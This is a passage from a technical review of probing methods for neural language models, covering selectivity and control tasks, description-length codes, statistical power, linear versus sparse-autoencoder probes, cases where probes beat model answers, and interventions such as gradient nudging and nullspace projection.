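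The estimated gain from using BERT for parts of speech was negative in six of the eleven languages, including −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, since a word's fixed vector can be computed from its BERT state. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative figures to finite training data, which made the function from BERT's states to parts of speech harder to learn. So even the best of 50 probes was affected by ease of extraction, which their definition of information leaves out. Choosing the most accurate probe is sound advice for bounding information, but with real datasets the result still depends on the probe.

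### Do the two criteria agree?

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* argues that selectivity and gain amount to nearly the same criterion. To compare them, one has to measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy. A probe's loss is the uncertainty that remains given its input plus the probe's own error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write $C$ for the control label. The two criteria are then

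$$\text{selectivity} = \big[H(C \mid \mathbf{h}) + \text{KL}_{C}\big] - \big[H(Z \mid \mathbf{h}) + \text{KL}_{Z}\big]$$

$$\text{estimated gain} = \big[H(Z \mid c(\mathbf{h})) + \text{KL}_{c}\big] - \big[H(Z \mid \mathbf{h}) + \text{KL}_{Z}\big]$$

The entropies do not change between probes on the same states, so both criteria favour a probe whose error on the real task is small relative to its error on the control. If the randomisation is perfect, the two criteria differ only by terms that depend on the labels and the random function.

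The experiments are much less convincing than the theory. They covered over 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, and compared how selectivity (in accuracy) and gain (in loss) ranked the probes. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would be complete agreement. The study calls the criteria highly correlated because these figures are similar to the correlations between accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, but those correlations are just as weak, at 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's review accepts that the criteria are equivalent both in theory and in experiments, but only the theoretical claim has good support. A researcher who switches from one criterion to the other may well choose a different probe.

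### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define ease of extraction precisely. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob has to obtain the probe too, so the total includes the bits that takes.

Their online code avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on its design, its starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train identical probes on those labels. Alice uses the predictions to encode the next block, and a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue through blocks ending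 at $t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_j \mid h_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Here is an invented example with 800 words and a yes-or-no label. The real label is whether the word is a noun, and the control label is random for each vocabulary word.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Real: bits per label | Real: total | Control: bits per label | Control: total |
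|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.6 | 240 |
| All 800 | | | 290 | | 620 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 800 bits, so the compression is about 2.8 for the real labels and 1.3 for the random ones. If both probes reach a loss of 0.15 bits per label after training on all 800 labels, the labels would take 120 bits in either case, provided Bob already had the finished probe. The remaining bits, 170 for the real labels and 500 for the random ones, can be regarded as the bits needed to describe the probe. Someone who compared only the losses of the finished probes would see no difference between the tasks.

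A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly, using few bits for those whose exact values hardly matter. Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for the online code, in kilobits of 1,024 bits. Layer 0 is the word vector before any context is added.

| States | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
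|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Sending all 950,028 real labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits, so the code for layer 1 is 53 times shorter. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Pimentel and colleagues' point about ambiguity explains why. A word vector without context does not determine whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but the word's random tag is always the same. The code for the random tags is still much longer, because the probe needs many more examples to learn them.

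The variational code gave similar lengths and also pruned the probe during training. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length also showed a larger difference between trained and untrained networks than accuracy did. On a separate part-of-speech dataset, the two networks differed by only 2 points in accuracy at layer 1, but the untrained network's code was 50% longer.

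Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. The real labels have a shorter code at layer 1, but the difference between real and control accuracy is larger at layer 2 (7.9 points against 5.6). Code length measures how easily a probe can learn the real labels. Selectivity measures how much more accurate the probe is on real labels than on arbitrary ones, so it also rises when words become harder to identify. Code length is therefore the more direct measure of whether one layer makes parts of speech easier to read than another.

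Code length is also more stable than accuracy. Across random seeds, accuracy was sometimes higher for layer 1 (97.48 to 97.31) and sometimes for layer 2 (97.48 to 97.38), while the code lengths kept the same order. But code length, like accuracy, still depends on the probe, so code lengths from a linear probe and a large network cannot be compared as measurements of the model alone.

### Accuracy against complexity

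Researchers can also report a range of probes instead of choosing one. Belinkov's review describes a second 2020 proposal, by Pimentel and other colleagues, to plot accuracy against complexity and look for probes that are both simple and accurate. One representation is then better than another for a property if it allows higher accuracy at the same complexity. Belinkov also cites a 2021 probe by Cao, Sanh and Rush that learns which of the model's weights to switch off but doesn't otherwise change them. It achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than a probe with a hidden layer.

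A probe's complexity is hard to measure. Hewitt and Liang made a linear probe pass everything through 10 intermediate numbers, and gave another probe a hidden layer of 10 units. Both have about 10,700 weights on ELMo's 1,024-number states. They score almost the same on real tags (97.0 and 97.2 per cent), but 64.0 and 80.6 per cent on random tags. The only important difference between them is the second probe's ReLU function, so counting weights doesn't capture most of the difference in how well they can memorise.

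### How many examples does a probe need?

Many claims in this field depend on differences of one or two points. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how much data a researcher needs to establish that one probing set-up beats another. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples on which two probes disagree. If probe A alone is right on $b$ of them and probe B alone on $c$, the statistic is

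$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose A alone is right on 60 test sentences and B alone on 40. The statistic is 400/100 = 4, just enough.

Zhu and colleagues then drew many samples of test data and considered a test set large enough if the test detected a difference in at least 80 per cent of the samples.

| Comparison | Property | Typical difference in accuracy | Test sentences needed |
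|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against BERT damaged by training on scrambled text | swapped neighbouring words | 9–15 points | 256 |
| BERT against averaged GloVe word vectors | tense | 1–5 points | 4,096 |
| Linear probe against a probe with 20 hidden units | swapped neighbouring words | 1–2 points | more than 16,384 |

A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to compare BERT with plain word vectors. For the last row, Zhu and colleagues conclude that there may be no difference.

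They also derive a recommended training set size from a theorem about how far a classifier's performance can be from the best possible. However, they miscount the possible settings of a linear probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each as $2^{32} \times 769$ instead of $2^{32 \times 769}$. For BERT against GloVe, the correct count raises one of their recommendations from about 325,000 training examples to over 100 million. About 16,000 were enough in the experiment, so the theorem's recommendation is far too high to help in planning. The figures in the table do not depend on the theorem.

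In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues are suitably cautious about comparing layers. One of their probes reached an AUROC of 0.780 at the model's sixteenth block and 0.765 at the end, but the variation between five random splits was larger than this difference, so they do not claim that the middle layer is better.

### Why linear probes work so often

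If a linear probe has little power to learn a task by itself, its success needs some explanation in the model. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, find one in the design of transformers. The output layer computes the score of each possible next word as a weighted sum of the final hidden state. Attention likewise passes information between positions by multiplying states by matrices. Suppose one of these components reads a feature from the state $h(c)$ of context $c$ with weights $w$. Two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the same value of the feature must then give the same sum:

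$$w \cdot h(c_1) = w \cdot h(c_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \cdot \big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0$$

The two states must have the same component along $w$, though they may differ in any direction perpendicular to it. The feature therefore has the same direction in every context, so a linear probe can find it.

The theorem assumes that a linear component can decode the feature, so it proves less than the title suggests. It does not show that tense, or any other chosen property, is such a feature. Transformers also have non-linear parts, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which only control where attention goes may not follow the rule.

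They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear one. The model was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same states was about 20 per cent accurate. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. A linear probe can therefore fail on states that the model's next component can use. It is most informative when that component also reads the states linearly.

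LSTM decoders meet this condition in part. They multiply the encoder's final state by weight matrices before applying any gate or tanh, so each unit first receives a weighted sum. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the state, but not necessarily one that the decoder computes.

### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to read a model's hidden states. They learn to reproduce those states using a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once, whereas the autoencoders in the translation experiments copy sentences. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to one recognisable concept, found without labels. If so, a probe on these units might need fewer examples or rely less on accidental cues.

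Sparse autoencoders have shown no general advantage for probing so far. Saurez and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines. They found a similar pattern in their own experiments, where they classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" using directions taken from class names such as "France". They first adjusted the hidden states with either a sparse autoencoder or a linear map learned from the class names alone. The linear map was more accurate in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. On Llama 3 8B, for example, it scored 53.5 per cent on emotions and the sparse autoencoder 38.3, though the sparse autoencoder was better at identifying languages, by 93.9 to 87.8.

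Saurez and colleagues did not set out to rank the methods, and each figure comes from the attention component that scored best, so both methods look better than they would on a fresh test. A sparse autoencoder may still help researchers discover a property that nobody thought to label. When they have already chosen the property, a plain linear probe is the baseline that other methods need to outperform.

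### Comparing a probe with what anyone can see

Even a simple, selective probe can detect something trivial. Wang and colleagues studied language model agents on long tasks, where the agent eventually has to condense its history of actions and results. They asked whether the hidden state just before an action shows that the agent needs to compress its history, or to recall something no longer in it. A language model labelled such moments in 2,521 task records containing 72,912 decision points. They kept all records of the same question in the same split.

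A long history is an obvious cue. The table compares the AUROC of the probes with that of classifiers given only surface features such as length.

| Input to the classifier | Need to compress | Need to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Metadata, including the type of tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Hidden state, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, one hidden layer | 0.827 | 0.763 |

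For compression, the probe scores 0.831, only 0.080 more than length and turn count alone. For recall, length and turn count are nearly useless, and the probe's lead over them is much larger. Adding a hidden layer to the probe doesn't help in either case, so the lead doesn't come from a more powerful probe.

Metadata is a weak baseline, however. A language model assigned the labels from the task records, so the wording of those records must contain clues to the labels. A probe might be detecting a phrase in the latest message, such as an error report. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran controls on the surface text. Such controls can be decisive. In the case that *PRISM* re-examined, a classifier given only the words detected awareness of being tested better than the probe did. Wang and colleagues claim only prediction, not that the agent acts on the information the probe detects.

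### What a probing result should report

Take the claim that a linear probe reads grammatical voice from a translation encoder with 92.8 per cent accuracy. To judge how much of that comes from the encoder, a reader needs:

- The type and size of the probe, any regularisation, and results for at least one smaller and one larger probe.
- The number of training and test examples, and how the researchers divided them.
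- The loss on held-out examples as well as the accuracy, since 83 per cent of the sentences are active.
- The score of a good classifier that sees only the text. The word "by" after a participle reveals many passives without any encoder.
- The score of the same probe on an untrained encoder.
- A control task with labels attached to something that recurs. For voice, each main verb could have a random label.
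- A description length, or a curve of accuracy against training size, if the claim is that the information is easy to read.
- The variation between random seeds, and a paired test for every comparison between models or layers.

Shi and colleagues' comparison of encoders easily passes the last of these tests. On 1,000 sentences, the probe made 72 errors with the translation encoder and 173 with the autoencoder. If it never misclassified the same sentence with both encoders, the statistic would be 101²/245, or about 42, and any shared errors would make it larger. Chance in the choice of test sentences cannot explain the gap, but a difference in how well the two encoders preserve individual words still might.

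## Can a model encode information without using it?

A linear probe can read the past tense from a translation encoder's states, and pass every check for memorisation, without showing that the decoder uses this information when it writes "étaient" instead of "sont". The decoder plays no part in training the probe. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing, and notes that early work largely assumed that models use what probes find.

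A state with two entries is enough to show the problem. Let $h_1$ be 1 for past sentences and −1 for the rest, let $h_2$ carry something else, and let the remainder of the network compute

$$\hat{y} = r(0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2)$$

A probe with weights of 1 and 0 reads tense perfectly, yet no change to $h_1$ can change the output.

Real networks can encode tense without using it for several reasons. The word "were" may have affected the state, and nothing in training removed the trace. Tense may be correlated with something the model does use, such as the word "yesterday", from which a probe could predict tense. Or an early layer may compute tense, but the later layers don't use it for this particular output.

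### Verb aspect in translation

The English sentence "He made dinner" does not show whether the speaker views the event as completed or in progress, a distinction linguists call aspect. A Spanish translation must use either "hizo la comida" (completed) or "hacía la comida" (in progress), and French has a similar pair of past tenses. The verb itself or another part of the English sentence may indicate which tense to use. For example, "I owned a car" takes the French imperfect, but "I owned a car for two years" takes the passé composé, the tense for completed events.

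In *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) asked whether a translation encoder captures aspect and whether the translations then express it. They trained neural systems on 3 million pairs of subtitles and labelled short English sentences by the tense in the reference translation. They then trained a linear probe to predict that tense from the encoder's vectors for 40,000 sentences, and tested it on four sets of 2,000. Three of these sets contained only verbs that translators render fairly often in each tense. They also checked the tense in the systems' own translations of the same sentences.

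The table gives percentages. A range such as 40–60 means that each tense accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of a verb's translations. The last column follows from the study's counts of each type of error.

| Target language | Verbs | Majority baseline | Probe | Translations with the reference tense | Same, among translations in one of the two tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | all | 64.6 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 91.7 |
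| French | 20–80 | 64.6 | 86.1 | 71.6 | 82.0 |
| French | 30–70 | 74.6 | 86.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| French | 40–60 | 72.6 | 77.1 | 67.2 | 79.8 |
| Spanish | all | 76.7 | 87.1 | 57.7 | 87.3 |
| Spanish | 20–80 | 52.4 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 76.3 |
| Spanish | 30–70 | 60.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 | 63.9 |
| Spanish | 40–60 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 65.5 |

Across all verbs, the probe scores 12 points higher than the translations in French and 29 points higher in Spanish. Vanmassenhove and colleagues conclude that the decoder loses some of the information about aspect, most likely because it must also choose and order words, while the probe has a single task. Belinkov's review cites the study as an example of a mismatch between a probe and its model.

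The error counts suggest a different explanation. Of the 2,000 French translations, 419 failed to match the reference, but only 143 of those used the wrong one of the two tenses. In the other 276, the automatic check recognised neither tense. It looked for verb forms on a list taken from another translation system, so it could miss a correct translation that used an unlisted verb. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that in Spanish, the systems often chose a third past tense.

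Among translations that used one of the two tenses, the decoder's choice matched the reference about as often as the probe's prediction did. A gap of 4 to 5 points remains only in the two middle French sets. The sentences left out may have been harder than average, so a fair comparison would score the probe on the same subset. Even so, most of the reported loss seems to come from how the study scored the translations.

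It is also unclear how much of the probe's success depends on context. A phrase-based system that used only short word sequences matched the French reference in 77.9 per cent of cases, nearly as often as the neural system, so the verb alone must be enough to determine the choice in many cases. On the most ambiguous French verbs, the probe beat the majority baseline by only 4.5 points.

### Properties that cannot help in training

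A more direct test is to train a model on data in which a property is useless, then probe for it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with a natural language inference dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. They selected the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The tense of the main verb never varies in these pairs, so a model trained only on them cannot use it to tell one answer from another. They built similar sets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other models on random samples of the same size from the full dataset.

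The probes had one hidden layer of 200 units, and the words that determined the label in the training sentences did not appear in the test sentences. The table shows probe accuracy on the final states of a bidirectional LSTM. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Initial word vectors | Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | tense | 80.4 | 78.4 |
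| Ready-made | subject's number | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Ready-made | object's number | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Random | tense | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| Random | subject's number | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Random | object's number | 63.9 | 62.0 |

Ravichander and colleagues found that making a property useless for a model's task barely lowered the probe's accuracy. The drop was less than 3 points in all four network designs they tested.

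The initial word vectors made a much larger difference, because pretrained vectors already reflect tense and number. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell by about 16 points. A probe on an inference model therefore partly measures what the word vectors learned from a different task. The same caution applies to Conneau and colleagues' translation encoders.

Even with random initial vectors, probing accuracy stayed above 60 per cent for properties that could not help the model with its task. However, these properties may not have been perfectly constant, because the automatic labels agreed with the standard ones only 88 to 89 per cent of the time and the tense of subordinate verbs could still vary.

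A second experiment avoids this objection by using artificial strings of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so the c had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

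Defenders of probing could reply that a property useless in one dataset may still be used in another. "The firms were ready" does not imply "The firms are ready", so a model trained on varied tenses might well rely on tense. The experiment does not rule this out, but it does show that probe accuracy is poor evidence for it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{unused} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{used})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{unused})} \times \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})}$$

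If a score of about 80 per cent is nearly as likely when the model cannot use tense as when it does, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, so the score hardly changes the odds.

The reply is stronger for general language models, because almost any property of text helps to predict the next word somewhere in their training data. But a property that helps with some predictions may not affect the answer being studied. How easily a probe can extract a property may indicate whether the model uses it better than the probe's accuracy does. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which Lovering and colleagues found that a property's description length, a measure of how hard it is to extract, was related to whether a model's predictions were consistent with that property.

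### Irrelevant details in the output scores

Irrelevant information can remain in the logits, the scores that a language model's output layer gives to the possible next tokens. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an image these scores retain. They gave three vision-language models pictures and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". The main set had 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, some of which they blurred or covered with noise. They trained linear probes on the hidden states and on the scores of varying numbers of top-ranked tokens, keeping all questions about an image in the same split.

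The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The colour and size columns give accuracy in per cent for the object in the question. The last two columns give prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Size | Amount of noise | Number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 85 | 89 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Scores of "yes" and "no" | 14 | 56 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
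| Scores of all variants of "yes" and "no" | 36 | 65 | 0.10 | 1.67 |
| About 30 to 40 top scores | 84 | 73 | 0.08 | 1.51 |
| About 15 times as many scores | 85 | 87 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

The scores of "yes" and "no" reveal little except the amount of noise, which affects the answer. With a few dozen scores, a probe can predict colour almost as well as it can from the hidden states. Colour often appears in the question, so the probe may partly recover the question's wording, but Fedzechkina and colleagues could also decode attributes that the question did not mention, though less accurately. They warn that the scores could leak private details, since many commercial services reveal the 20 highest. With only those 20, accuracy on colour was still 37 to 48 per cent.

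Linear algebra helps to explain why so much survives. If $h$ is the state that enters the output layer and $U$ is that layer's matrix, the scores are $s = Uh$. The vocabulary is much larger than the state, so if the columns of $U$ are linearly independent,

$$h = (U^\top U)^{-1} U^\top s$$

The full set of scores then determines the state exactly. Information is lost only when someone looks at only a few of the scores or when the model selects a single token.

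Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on which output we consider. The number of objects in the background, for example, affects the full set of scores. But Fedzechkina and colleagues report that such irrelevant attributes do not in practice change the probability of answering "yes" or "no", so even information in the last layer may have contributed nothing to the answer.

### Correct probes and wrong answers

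In these cases the model encodes information it does not need. Researchers have recently focused more on the opposite case, in which a probe recovers the correct answer to a question that the model answers wrongly. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, took 80 questions from a causal reasoning benchmark in which the text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on questions that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to these 80. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was at least 96.9 per cent accurate, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

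Ding and Zhang paired each question with a counterfactual version that swaps cause and effect, which changes the correct answer, so the probe has to change its prediction too. As controls, they trained probes on random labels, which averaged 64 to 69 per cent accuracy, and chose the layer in advance, which still gave at least 91.9 per cent. Applying the model's own output layer to intermediate states gave only 50 to 58 per cent, so the probe was detecting information that the output layer could not yet decode.

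Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is still partly confounded with the format of the question. The two versions of a question name cause and effect in opposite orders, so a probe might tell them apart by their wording. The random-label control cannot detect this because it gives both versions the same label. Probes trained on one phrasing averaged 67.2 per cent on four others, which suggests some dependence on wording.

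Ding and Zhang therefore rest their claim on a stricter set of questions, which separates direct causes from common causes and correlations. The probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own yes-or-no answers were both right on all of these questions, so there was no gap between them to explain. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six question types out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of those two types fell to 8.3 per cent, although the model still answered every question of that type correctly.

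Asking the original questions differently gives better evidence that the models can work out the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse arrow, it was right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.3 per cent on a plain yes-or-no question. The correct choice appears to have always been option A, so a preference for A could have raised the score. But when A and B stood for "yes" and "no", the same model chose A less than 40 per cent of the time.

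Ding and Zhang replaced hidden states in an experiment, but the result adds little evidence on this question. Copying in the state from a question the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a random state. They replaced the state after the last layer, so this only gave the model the other question's answer.

### Two readings of the gap

When a probe is right and the model is wrong, the model may have computed the right answer but failed to output it. Or the probe may have computed an answer that the model never did. For example, a linear probe could subtract two totals that an arithmetic network had kept separate.

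*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar case in vision-language models. Before the model answered, probes could identify the items in the correct solution more accurately than they could predict whether the model's answer would be right. According to the paper, identifying these items does not show that a single decoder could reconstruct the whole solution.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) combine most of the controls that help to separate the two readings. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. In half of the arguments, a small change had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964, although each test used a logical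 structure absent from the probe's training data.

The first possibility to rule out is that the wording gives the answer away. A measure of word overlap reached 0.759, and a probe on a separate text encoder reached 0.642. The probe on the model still reached 0.897 on 73 false conclusions built from nearly the same words as the true ones. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses similar baselines on queries with misleading surface cues. Such results show that the model's processing made the answer easier to read, but the probe might still have completed the final step itself.

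The model's own output scores provide a stronger test, because nobody trains them on the probe's labels. Villuri and colleagues took the score for "yes" minus the score for "no",

$$m = s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$$

and found that it separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.887. The model itself had therefore computed most of what the probe found. It answered "yes" whenever $m$ was above zero, but $m$ was above zero for every argument, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the threshold, with a value fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect.

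Both readings could explain the probe's remaining lead over the output scores, which was about 0.08 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.01 (0.989 against 0.980) for an 8-billion-parameter model. In a task about following directions on a grid, the proposed answer alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. On long paths, the probe reached only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54, so neither showed much sign of a hidden answer.

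Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample that shows why probe accuracy on wrong answers can mislead. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state be $Z$ itself. Suppose the model computes the scores

$$s = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. A probe on the state gives the correct answer in all of those cases. But the second score is −2 or −1 depending on $Z$, so the correct answer can be read from the scores just as well. The model lost no information about $Z$ in computing its scores, and only the rule for choosing an answer failed.

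*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the last layer found the correct value for 73.9 per cent of the questions a model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that the value is "present but not used". Without a comparison with the output scores, the result does not show where the model went wrong.

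Ravulapalli and Chadha propose training one decoder on the final state and another on the candidate answers' scores, then comparing them on the same questions. They tried this on Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of six tasks belonged to a given name. On 193 wrong answers, the state decoder was 14.0 per cent accurate and the score decoder 18.1 per cent, and their losses did not differ detectably. Guessing among the six tasks would score 16.7 per cent, and each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test was too weak to show whether the state contains information that the scores lack. Even if a better-trained decoder found more in the state than in the scores, the decoder itself could have computed the extra information, and only an intervention on the state could show whether the model uses it.

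## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe reads?

To test whether a model uses information, a researcher changes that information while the model is running. For example, the researcher can replace a translation encoder's state $h$ with an edited state $\tilde{h}$ in which the tense is different or missing, leave everything else alone, and let the decoder finish. If "étaient" becomes "sont" in the translation, the decoder depended on something that the edit changed.

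Almost any damage to a state can alter the output, so the result needs a comparison. Let $r$ be the remainder of the network and $D$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their word probabilities. The edit is informative if

$$D\big(r(h),\, r(\tilde{h})\big) > D\big(r(h),\, r(h + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \|\varepsilon\| = \|\tilde{h} - h\|$$

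where $\varepsilon$ is a random change of the same size. The studies below differ mainly in how they make the edit and in how closely they match the random one.

### Nudging a state along the probe's gradient

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) edited the states of an LSTM language model to test subject-verb agreement. An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The model passes if it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The test set had 41 real sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, which keep the grammar but replace the words at random so that the model can't use meaning to choose the verb form.

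Probes had already suggested where the errors began. In sentences that the model got wrong, the subject's number was harder to read from the very first step, before any distracting noun appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the model just after the subject, applied a probe to its hidden states and cell states, and moved those states a short way in the direction that reduces the probe's loss $L$. For a logistic regression probe with weights $w$, the step is

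$$\tilde{h} = h - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = h + \eta\,(z - p)\,w$$

where $z$ is the correct label, $p$ is the probe's probability, and $\eta$ is the step size, which they set to 0.5. The more wrong the probe is, the further the state moves. In the worked example with two-entry states, the probe had weights (0.75, 0) and wrongly gave "He opens the window", with state (0.4, −1), a probability of 0.57 of being past. One such step moves the state to (0.18, −1) and lowers the probability to 0.53.

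The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the real sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense ones. There were only 41 real sentences, so the first gain is just three more correct answers (35 instead of 32). The second is a net gain of 18 out of 369, which is stronger evidence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", "suggest" scored slightly higher than "suggests" before the edit. The edit lowered the score of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and hardly changed that of "suggests" (−5.75 to −5.69).

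Giulianelli and colleagues report no random edits for comparison, but there is no reason to expect random damage to favour the correct verb, so it is a poor explanation for the improvement. They also found no strong change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. The improvement is evidence that the model's later steps respond to the direction the probe found. It does not make the model a better language model, because the edit relied on the correct answer, which the model does not have.

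### Removing a direction by projection

One can also take information away. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}$$

deletes the component of any state along $w$. Because $w \cdot Ph = 0$, the probe computes the same sum for every sentence afterwards and can no longer tell them apart.

In two dimensions, suppose that past-tense states average (2, 1), non-past states average (−1, 2), and the probe has weights (3, 4) and constant −7.5. It gives the two averages sums of 2.5 and −2.5, so it separates them. Projection gives

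$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 \\ 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old probe now gives both averages −7.5. But the averages still differ, and a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives them sums of 1 and −2. Tense is still readable, so the researcher has to train a new probe on the projected states, project again, and repeat until no new probe beats the majority baseline. In this example, the second projection sends every state to (0, 0), which removes tense along with everything else. Real states have hundreds of dimensions, so they can lose some without losing everything, but each round removes at least one.

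Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this procedure, iterative nullspace projection, in 2020 as a way to remove bias from models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used it to test whether a model uses a given property. They removed six properties, one at a time, from the last layer of BERT and checked whether BERT could still name each word of the text. In the main experiment the word was visible, so BERT was 94 per cent accurate before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

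| Property removed | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
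| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

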